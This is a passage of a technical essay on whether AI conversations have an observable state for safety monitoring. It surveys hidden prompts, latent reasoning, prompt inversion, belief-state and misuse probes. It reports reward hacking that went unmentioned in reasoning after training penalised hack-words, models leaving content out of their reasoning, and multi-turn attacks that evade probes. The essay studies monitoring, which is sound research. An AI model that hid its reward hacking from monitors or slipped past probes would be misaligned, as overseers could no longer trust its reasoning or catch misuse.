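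Rounding slightly weakens the second premise. Computers round after each addition, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result. A busy server may group its additions differently from one request to the next, so the same context can yield slightly different logits. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores highest, and the replies may then diverge even at a temperature of zero. Recording more text doesn't prevent this, but rounding can be treated as part of the randomness of sampling. This is a good approximation as long as the rounding errors don't depend systematically on earlier turns.

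The remaining part is the user, whom Soatto and colleagues treat as an outside system with "its own intent and dynamics". Widening the boundary to include the user doesn't let the operator observe that intent. The novelist and the person in earnest from the earlier example still have the same token history, and no log the operator could keep would distinguish them until they act differently.

### An exact state that almost never recurs

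Suppose the homework service does have the complete context at turn 12 and wants to know how likely a harmful reply is. It would have trouble estimating this from earlier chats in the same state, because short openings such as "hi" recur across chats, but an exact match by turn 12 is very unlikely. Within a single run, a match is impossible. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014), a paper on learning by trial and error, states that "no history ever repeats". Each history is longer than the one before it, so a learner can't visit the same one twice, and it learns nothing by counting visits. Training data is also far too small to cover the possibilities. Zekri and colleagues compare the 5 × 10^11 tokens in GPT-3's training text with about 10^9632 possible transitions.

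The service can get around this for one context by submitting it repeatedly. If 10,000 independent replies contain no harmful one, the chance of a harmful reply is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to that context. If the next student spells one word differently, the service is in a new state with no data, and the definition of a state gives no basis for reusing the old result. The service also can't rerun the student to find out what they would have typed next.

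Hutter names two standard remedies: measuring how similar two histories are, or sorting histories into groups and treating each group as one state. *Predictive Representations of State* describes a common version of the second, which uses a simple function of past observations, such as the last k, as the state. Similar wording is an unreliable guide to whether two histories should be treated alike, because "ask before each deletion" and "don't ask before each deletion" are opposite instructions that differ by one word.

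Hutter also proves that the groups don't have to predict the future correctly. If all histories in a group have nearly the same best achievable score after each possible action, a controller that sees only the group can do nearly as well as one that reads the full history. The number of groups it needs has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. This suggests that a small state might be enough for a controller that can only continue, block or stop. But sorting the histories correctly requires knowing roughly how risky each one is, which is what the service was trying to find out.

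### How far a few tokens can move a reply

Early work on controllability treated the tokens as the state. Soatto and colleagues define a model as controllable, in the basic sense, if for every meaningful sentence there is a first token that makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence in a finite number of steps. Their stricter definition for chatbots requires that, from any context, some finite series of user inputs can bring the last ℓ tokens of the window to any desired values. They prove that a chatbot meets this definition if varying one particular token, with the rest of the context fixed, takes the model through every possible response exactly once, which is a demanding condition for a real model. Their conclusion that trained chatbots are controllable rests on a similar assumption about meanings, which they call "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say would take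 too many resources to test.

Bhargava and colleagues ran experiments instead. To get the 97% success rate mentioned earlier, they took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens and used an automated search to find a short prompt to put in front of each one. In a harder test of the same three models, the targets were the 75 next tokens that the model rated most likely after each of 25 passages. Prompts of up to ten tokens could produce these targets at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets from the whole vocabulary, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%, but a few tokens that the model had rated among the least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

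The second experiment is also a same-state test. It shows that the most recent text, in this case the passage, is not a state by itself. When the passage stays the same but the ten tokens before it change, on average at least 63 different tokens can come next.

These are models from 2023, and each test concerns a single token, which is much easier to control than a whole harmful answer. The prompts also came from a search and not from ordinary users. With ordinary instructions, steering is less precise. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told them how far off they were. Without examples to imitate, none of the three could reach the full range within five turns, and the stories often overshot the target. (Cheng and colleagues call each reply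 a state, but in their equations the next reply depends on all earlier replies and inputs, so the latest one alone doesn't qualify.)

A safety controller has to account for how far an input can move the output, even if the input can't move it precisely. If the homework service groups contexts by their recent text or by a risk score, each group may contain contexts that differ by only a few tokens but lead to very different replies. An upper limit on the chance of harm has to hold for the worst context in the group, so it can be close to 1 even when nearly all the others are harmless.

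## Whether the state can be recovered from what an observer sees

Most observers lack the complete token history, but they might be able to work out the missing part from the replies. In control theory, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs determine the state it started in, and reconstructible if its past inputs and outputs determine the state it is in now.

The deletion assistant from earlier shows the difference. Suppose an auditor starts watching partway through a session. She knows how the rule works, sees every event from then on, and learns after each deletion whether it broke the rule. She doesn't know whether the session had no rule when she arrived, a rule with nothing confirmed, or a rule with an unused confirmation. If the next event is R ("ask before each deletion"), she knows the current state, because R leads to the same class from all three. But she can never determine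 the initial state, because everything she sees after R would be the same whichever state the session started in. If the next two events are deletions instead, she can work out both states. Two permitted deletions mean there was no rule, two breaches mean there was a rule with nothing confirmed, and a permitted deletion followed by a breach means there was an unused confirmation. If she sees only confirmations, she can't determine either state.

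A controller needs reconstructibility because it acts on the present state. An incident investigator also wants the earlier states. Whether an observer can recover these states depends heavily on which events occur. For each pair of classes, some sequence of future events would distinguish them, but a real session follows only one sequence. An evaluator can choose the events and try two deletions, while a monitor sees only what happens in the session, which may be all confirmations until the deletion that matters.

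### The classical test

For linear systems, a short calculation settles whether the initial state is recoverable. Let the state x be a list of n numbers that follows x(t+1) = A x(t), and let an instrument read y(t) = M x(t). The successive readings are then M x(0), MA x(0), MA² x(0) and so on. The system is observable exactly when the stacked matrix

[M; MA; …; MA^(n−1)]

has rank n. Take a cart that rolls along a track at constant speed, so that its state is its position and speed and A = [1 1; 0 1]. If the instrument reads the position, the stacked matrix is [1 0; 1 1], which has rank 2, and two readings are enough because their difference is the speed. If the instrument reads only the speed, the matrix is [0 1; 0 1], which has rank 1. No number of readings will then reveal where the cart started.

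This test applies only to the first line of the shift register from the previous section, because φ, the transformer, is not linear. With three slots and an observer who sees only the newest one, M = [0 0 1] and MA = [0 0 0], so the rank is 1 out of 3. The two older tokens drop out of the window unseen. The observer can learn about them only through φ, because they influence which tokens the model produces next. Liu and colleagues explain that a 1977 extension of the test covers nonlinear systems only if they are smooth, since it measures how the outputs change when the state changes by a tiny amount, and a token can't change by a tiny amount. For discrete states, the only general method is to search through the possible states and check which ones give the same outputs. GPT-3 has 10^9628 states, which is too many to search.

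### Reading the window back

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) avoid the search with a much simpler argument in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, the published version of the same work. They assume that the model picks each token deterministically and let φ be any function. Their first theorem is that the last t tokens of the window are reconstructible after t steps, and that the full window is reconstructible once t reaches its length, c.

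The proof is short, and a three-slot window shows how it works. The observer starts out knowing none of the tokens in the window, so it is (?, ?, ?). When the model produces "the", that token goes into the last slot and the window becomes (?, ?, the). After "cat" and "sat", it is (the, cat, sat), and the observer knows the whole window. The argument also works when the software samples its tokens, as long as the observer sees the sampled tokens.

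Because φ can be anything, the theorem holds even for a program that prints the same word forever. That program's output is the same whatever the window first contained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee observability. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls current transformer models observable, on the assumption that the observer also sees the initial prompt, which leaves nothing to recover. Liu and colleagues add that an observer may not need the exact prompt, only one that leads to the same continuations, which is the same idea as a Nerode class.

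So the theorem recovers text that the observer has already read. This doesn't help the homework service, which has a complete log at turn 12 but doesn't know what the model will do with that text. Liu and colleagues also conclude that text-only models without hidden prompts "cannot be used as Trojan Horses". This is right if the danger is an instruction hidden in the state. But a developer could also train a model to behave badly after some innocuous phrase, and an observer who saw the phrase in the window still wouldn't know what it triggers. The paper mentions such changes to the weights but analyzes only hidden prompts.

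The condition that the window has refilled is also hard to meet. A window of a million tokens takes a million tokens to refill, and chat services normally keep the system prompt in place instead of letting it drop out. The system prompt, which the observer most wants to know, may therefore stay hidden for the whole conversation.

### When the model passes itself vectors

The reading-back argument works because the model and the observer receive the same token. Choosing a token discards almost everything in the logits, and only the chosen token goes into the context window. If the model instead fed back a vector, K y(t) for some matrix K, while the observer still saw only a word, the model would receive more information than the observer.

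Liu and colleagues prove that, for some K and some deterministic φ, this makes the system neither observable nor reconstructible. They construct a case in which the feedback keeps the vectors inside a bounded region, and the visible word is the same everywhere in that region. As a simplified example, let the hidden state be a number x between 0 and 1 that becomes 1 − x at each step, and let the screen show "OK" for every number in that range. The hidden state alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 if it starts at 0.2, and between 0.4 and 0.6 if it starts at 0.4. The screen shows "OK" at every step in both cases, so the observer can't work out the first value or the latest one.

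This proves that such a system is possible, but not that any trained model works this way. If no later message can reveal the difference between two starting values, they are the same state by Nerode's definition, and the difference is harmless to anyone who cares only about the output. A difference is a safety problem if some later message can push the hidden number out of the range from one starting value but not the other. The observer then has no warning, because the two conversations looked identical up to that message.

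### Experiments with one hidden slot

To test real models, Liu and colleagues added a slot to the window that the user can't see and that doesn't shift. Its contents x₀ follow

x₀(t+1) = h(x₀(t)) + g(y(t)),

where g is what the model's latest output writes into the slot and h is what the slot keeps from before. They tried four versions. In the simplest, the slot holds one fixed token from the vocabulary, like a one-word system prompt. In another it holds a fixed vector that matches no token, made by averaging ten random ones. The other two act as a hidden memory. One rewrites the slot at each step with a weighted mix of the m tokens that the model currently rates most likely, and the other averages each new mix half and half with the old contents.

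The researchers drew between 20 and 100 user prompts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B on each prompt with every candidate for the hidden part. There were 100 candidate tokens for the fixed-token version, and for the memory versions the unknown was m, with 20 possible values. The models used greedy decoding, which means that they always took the top-scoring token. For each prompt p and output length τ, up to 100 tokens, the score was

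Q_τ(p) = the largest number of different hidden runs that produce the same visible text.

A score of 1 would mean the visible text always identifies the hidden run. The table gives the largest such group as a share of all candidates.

| Hidden slot | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| One fixed vector that matches no token | 70% | 15% |
| Mix of the top m tokens, rewritten at each step | 80% | 30% |

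The version with the running average was not observable either. In the first row, 35% means that about 35 of the 100 hidden tokens were compatible with the same text, even after 100 words or word pieces of output. The score records only the largest such group, so the other candidates may have been less well hidden. Nearly every candidate produced its own sequence of logits, so the model differed internally even when the text was identical. A provider could switch between candidates that give the same text without the user noticing.

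A better-chosen user message helps a lot, as two deletions helped the auditor. In a further test on GPT-2 with 1,000 candidate tokens, Liu and colleagues searched for the message that would best separate the candidates. The message they found cut the largest unseparated group to about 1% of the candidates, or ten tokens, and did much better than hand-written messages such as "Print the first token:". It still didn't identify every candidate, and it was much less effective against the two memory versions.

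These percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and a real system prompt can run to thousands of tokens, which influence the replies far more than one stray token in front of a film review. Greedy decoding also hides small changes in the logits, because the observer sees only the highest-scoring token. An observer who sends the same message many times to a model that samples could estimate the probabilities, and might distinguish hidden prompts that produce identical replies under greedy decoding. A monitor that sees each reply only once can't do this. Liu and colleagues leave other decoding methods to future work. They also didn't measure whether the candidates they couldn't separate would ever lead to different safety outcomes. Most of them probably wouldn't, since they were random single tokens.

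The counting argument depends less on old models. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^τ texts of length τ, so an observer of a deterministic model can't distinguish more than V^τ hidden prompts. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and there are about 3 × 10^40 ways to choose ten of them to average, so the observer would need at least nine visible tokens to tell all the averages apart. If a hidden prompt could be any sequence of 2,000 tokens, the observer would need at least 2,000 visible tokens. Real prompts are ordinary prose, which lowers the requirement, and a controller needs only the part of the prompt that affects safety. This limit doesn't explain why the experiments failed, because a single output token has enough possible values to distinguish 100 candidates.

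### Hidden prompts and withheld reasoning in current services

Suppose two homework services run the same model, but only one has a particular instruction in its system prompt. Under that instruction, if a student has mentioned being distressed, the assistant should answer questions about medicines by asking how the student is. The two services could give the same replies for eleven turns and differ only at the twelfth. An outside evaluator who sees only the replies can discover the difference by making a distressed remark and then asking about medicines, but she has to think of that combination. The operator that wrote the prompt already knows about the instruction, but it would have the same difficulty with any hidden text the developer had added.

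Some of this concealment is deliberate. Liu and colleagues point out that a prompt's designer wants the largest group of indistinguishable candidates to be as big as possible, so that nobody can extract the prompt, while the user wants it to be as small as possible, to avoid surprises. Hiding the prompt better therefore makes the model harder for outsiders to predict. An observer who can read the activations may be able to recover the hidden text, but outsiders rarely have that access.

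The effect of withheld reasoning depends on whether the software keeps it after each reply. If the software deletes it, an operator that has the rest of the text can reconstruct the state at the start of the next turn, but not the state partway through the previous reply. Like the auditor after R, the operator knows enough to keep controlling the conversation but not enough to find out why the model gave a harmful answer. If the software keeps old reasoning, as it seems to with newer Claude models, the hidden part of the state remains and grows with each turn.

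### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model improves its performance but leaves less of its reasoning visible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation before it has to produce a token, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. An anonymous source told The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which allows more computation before each token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but didn't deny that it uses recurrence.

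A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If the loop ends there and only the token goes into the context window, the token history is still a complete state, and the reading-back theorem still holds. Liu and colleagues' second theorem, which covers vector feedback, applies only if the model carries over to the next step a vector that nobody could recompute from the text. Public descriptions of Astra suggest that its loop ends once it produces the token.

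Observability in the control theorist's sense may therefore be unaffected, even though people learn less from reading the reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader term, monitorability, that captures this loss. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Unlike observability, monitorability is a matter of degree and depends on who is reading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition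 student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that relies on written steps may therefore have none to read, even on fairly hard problems.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is text in the context window, so it is part of the state, and an observer who has a copy of it knows that part exactly. People and monitoring software also use it as a sensor, reading it to find out how the model is arriving at its answer. But the reasoning can omit parts of that process even when the observer has every token.

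Google accidentally produced an example during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

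A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the signs in the solutions are roughly proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty changed the monitor's signal more than the behavior it was supposed to measure. An estimate of the safety state that was accurate early in training would have increasingly overstated safety as training continued, and nothing in the reasoning would have revealed the error.

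The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But in a comparable Google run where the grading could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. AISI's tests support this explanation. They found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy avoids making the reasoning a worse sensor, but the sensor is still incomplete, because the reasoning already failed to mention about one hack in nine when the run began.

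## Hidden activations as the state

When written reasoning leaves something out, an observer with enough access can examine the hidden activations. Whether these are a state depends on which activations are included. For each token, Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, computes 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, or 131,072 in total.

A standard transformer needs only some of these to continue a conversation. At each layer, the model uses the key-value cache to process the newest token and adds that token's vectors to the cache. So the cache and the newest token determine the next cache and the probabilities for the next token. They therefore meet both conditions for a state, and the software could delete the text at this point without affecting the reply.

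The network needs more than the last token's vector to continue. At the top layer, this vector determines the probabilities of the next token, but to process that token the network also uses the cached vectors of every earlier position. The vector resembles the single bit in the deletion example, which predicted the next output but couldn't be updated. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments. They found that distances between individual hidden vectors were noisy and often corresponded poorly to differences in meaning. They compare language models to delay systems, whose next step depends on a stretch of the past rather than a single moment.

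The model computes the cache from the tokens, so the cache adds no predictive information to the token history. The activations also take up far more space than the tokens. At 16 bits per number, one token's activations in Qwen3.5-9B fill about 2 million bits, whereas 17 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000. The activations could still be useful if the network merges histories whose differences don't matter, which would make the state smaller, or if it arranges the important information so that a simple instrument can read it.

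### Different prompts give different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the network almost never merges histories. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the type behind nearly all chat models. Suppose a developer draws the starting weights at random from a bell curve, or from any other distribution with a density. The developer then trains the model for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, which are small changes to the weights that reduce its prediction error. If the step sizes are between 0 and 1, then with probability one

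s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ),

where s and s′ are prompts that fit in the window, θ is the list of trained weights, and r is the final vector at the last token. A map with this property is called injective, or one-to-one.

The proof relies on r being a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance h(θ) between their vectors is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors therefore proves that almost all settings do. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ.

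A toy network with three weights illustrates the set of weights for which two different prompts give the same final vector. Let the numbers a and b represent the tokens A and B, and let the final vector, here a single number, be the last token's number plus w times the first token's number. The prompt A B gives b + wa, and the prompt B A gives a + wb. The difference is (b − a)(1 − w), which is zero only if a = b or w = 1. These conditions define two planes in the three-dimensional space of possible weights (a, b, w), and a random draw lands on one of them with probability zero.

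Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't push the weights onto such a plane, which could cause a collision. A gradient step stretches and bends the space of weights but, except on a set of measure zero, doesn't flatten a region with volume into one without volume. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, and the argument for random weights still applies. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

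The guarantee fails if someone manually gives two tokens identical input vectors, because swapping one for the other then leaves the hidden activations unchanged. The proof also doesn't cover networks with non-smooth components or quantized weights (weights rounded to a small set of values to save memory).

Rounding also limits how many prompts the last token's vector can distinguish. If software stores this vector in Qwen3.5-9B as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the vector has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a vector. The model accepts much longer prompts, up to 262,144 tokens. Nearly all possible prompts of these lengths are gibberish, so the collisions may never matter in practice. The cache doesn't have this limit because it grows with every token.

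The researchers also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared about 5 billion pairs in each test. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 10^−6 apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Quantizing the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions and increased the smallest distances by factors of about 1.5 to 5.

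### Reading the prompt back

If different texts produce different vectors, an observer who has the vectors can work out the text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the vectors at every position of one layer. It starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. A text of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but nobody has published an efficient exact method for it.

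SIPIT checks real tokens throughout. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) instead adjust a continuous vector until it nearly reproduces the observed one, and only then pick a token. On ten-token prompts from web pages, again with GPT-2 Small, their method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly at the standard setting and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster. The slower method's one advantage is that it detects its own mistakes. After a wrong token, the mismatch between the recomputed and observed vectors jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

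Most of the errors involved common function words, whose input vectors lie close to many others, while words with more content had almost no errors. This could matter for safety, because a rule such as "ask before each deletion" depends on the function word "before".

### Why a perfect copy is not enough

A state that preserves the whole history exactly doesn't compress it. Two different histories never share such a state, so the same-state test has no pairs to compare. A smaller state would have to be computed from the activations by discarding most of what they contain, and injectivity doesn't help anyone choose what to discard.

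Nor does it mean that the important part is easy to read. The whole history of the deletion assistant fits into a single number x. Write R as the digit 1, C as 2 and D as 3, and after each event with digit d set

x ← (x + d)/10.

Starting from zero, the events R, C, D give 0.1, then 0.21, then 0.321. Every history has a different number, and the update needs only the old number and the new event. But if the user states the rule and 500 deletions follow, the rule is recorded in the 501st decimal place, so an instrument that reads ten digits can't show whether there was ever a rule.

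A real transformer doesn't have to bury old instructions like this, because attention can reach any token in the window. But its activations are useful as a state only if the differences that matter are larger than the measurement error. Nikolaou and colleagues give such a condition for prompt recovery. At each step, SIPIT identifies the next token correctly if the error in the observed vector is less than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce given the text so far. The 0.001 gap in Llama's first layer shows how small such distances can be, though it was measured between whole prompts, not between candidates for the same position.

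### Small errors that stay hidden

Measurement error would matter less if it faded as the conversation continued. Jaca and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added random noise of size 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the vectors that represent the prompt and let the model continue with greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the runs with and without noise at first produced identical text, and the distance between their hidden vectors could shrink. At some point the noise changed which token scored highest. That token became part of the context, and the two runs quickly separated.

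Shortly before two conversations diverge, their activations can be nearly the same and even getting closer. A controller that treats nearby activations as the same state therefore can't detect the coming divergence. The paper calls this behavior chaotic, but the distances between activations grew in jumps and smooth exponential growth generally fitted them poorly, so the model has no well-defined rate at which errors grow.

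Jaca and colleagues also tested where the noise persists by letting each token attend only to the most recent w tokens. For intermediate values of w, the runs produced identical new tokens until the disturbed prompt had left the window, so they never diverged. With a wider window, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs eventually diverged.

Diverging words are not necessarily a problem for safety control, because replies sampled from exactly the same state can also differ. A controller only needs the probability of a harmful reply to be similar. Jaca and colleagues measured distances between hidden vectors and between sentence meanings, but not changes in any safety outcome. They ran their trajectory experiments on only one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

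### Belief states in the activations

A more hopeful line of work asks whether the network organizes its activations around the quantities that matter for prediction. It uses hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the hidden state, but can calculate a probability for each possibility. This list of probabilities is the belief state, η. After a token x, the new belief state is

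η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1),

where the entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, and dividing by η T(x) 1 makes the new probabilities add up to one. The belief state therefore meets both conditions for a state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin flip. An observer who starts partway through and sees 0 then 1 knows that the coin flip comes next. If the observer sees 1 then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token therefore has the same odds in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. A model trained to predict only the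 next token might treat the two cases alike, and it would then predict the following token less accurately.

In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, and the belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern there. The transformer's final layer gave 64 numbers per token. The researchers used linear regression to find the best fit of the form

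b ≈ W a + c,

where a is the activation vector, b the correct belief state, W a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector. The projected activations reproduced the fractal. A fit on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%, and when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

The result was different for a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on them. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The network's layers together contained the whole pattern of these states, though no single layer did. Distances between belief states in the network closely matched the true distances (R² of 0.95) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that were not yet needed to predict the next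 token, and a monitor that read only the last layer would have missed them.

This shows that the belief state is present and easy to read, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the activations, so a language model could store only a compressed version of it.

### From toy processes to language models

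In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of six ready-made open models (about 2 to 9 billion parameters) strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to work out the process from the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to do this, after which its predictions stopped improving. A linear fit to the activations then recovered the belief state, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and the model.

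They also tested whether the models use the belief state encoded in their activations. When they replaced it at the last ten positions with a different one, the predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting random beliefs didn't have this effect. But a belief state contains the next-token probabilities, and the intervention may have worked through those alone. The linear fits also somewhat overstate how well the models represent belief states. Activations from strings with almost no memory gave surprisingly high scores for most of the processes, although the full processes usually still scored higher.

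The models in this study had learned from natural text, but the prompts contained only strings of letters. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead used ordinary-looking documents with a known hidden variable. Gemma-2-2B wrote the documents while software shifted its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The direction was the hidden variable, and at each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to a neighboring one. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents. Because he controlled the hidden variable, he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about it after each token.

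The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The reading identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. But a control model had an R² of 0.41 after training on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing each direction in the recent text, and only a small part from learning how the direction changes. Each token carried very little evidence about the direction, and tokens may also carry very little evidence about a user's intentions.

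Neither study reads a belief about a naturally occurring variable from a large model during an ordinary conversation. The homework service would need something like the probability that a user is at risk, but no ideal observer exists to provide the correct value for the regression. Developers use human or machine labels instead, and a reading that fits the labels at the start of a conversation may not fit them later.

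### Readings that change their meaning

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed by "yes" or "no", and fitted a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's reading along this direction from the true answer's, then summed the differences to get a margin. If the true answer reads 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the readings are swapped, it subtracts 3.

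In a short warm-up, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers to two questions. The margin for other science questions became negative, and so did the margin for a direction fitted to ethical questions. The direction might have measured only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

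The new direction still worked for general science questions, but it flipped for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's accuracy on the same questions changed in a similar way.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
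| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reading therefore stayed roughly in line with the model's answers while both moved away from the truth. It might still help predict what the model will say. But an operator using it as a lie detector would get reassuring readings during the chakra conversation, and the detector would pass a routine check with general science questions.

The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When a script had two chatbots argue about whether they were conscious, the reading flipped with each speaker, and it barely moved after a clearly fictional story. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be harder to monitor in this way. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing activations along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation,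 which is a risk for any controller that steers activations with learned barriers. Because each conversation needs its own set of questions, they tested only a few, some of them deliberately extreme.

A different weakness of the Assistant Axis is that its reading depends mostly on the latest message. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures lower it, while technical questions and how-to requests keep it high. In the homework conversation it would probably fall at turn 8 and recover at turn 12, when the earlier remark matters most. High readings carry some information, because harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end of the axis in their tests. But those tests used openly harmful questions, and the question about the medicine looks harmless.

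### Probes for misuse across turns

Companies already use small classifiers called probes, which read a model's activations and give a score for misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The training data included short prompts and conversations of several turns, but no very long prompts. In the multi-turn attacks, the user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious later. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text rather than activations.

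| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed multi-turn attacks | False alarms on harmless multi-turn chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 8% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 36% | 3% |
| Google's selected probe, highest short-window average | 9% | 3% | 26% | 11% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 75% |
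| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 14% | 20% |

The failure on long prompts comes mostly from averaging scores across all tokens. The long test prompts ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only about 0.01% of a plain average. Taking the highest score from any short stretch fixes this, and Google's selected probe does so with ten-token windows.

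Multi-turn attacks are harder to detect because the harm may lie in how the messages fit together. Every detector in the full comparison that flagged less than a quarter of the harmless multi-turn chats missed more multi-turn attacks than short ones. The linear probe that missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks flagged three quarters of the harmless chats. The false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 harmless chats, and small differences between detectors mean little. A detector that takes the maximum score over short windows can't combine a remark at turn 8 with a question at turn 12 unless the network has already combined them in the activations at turn 12.

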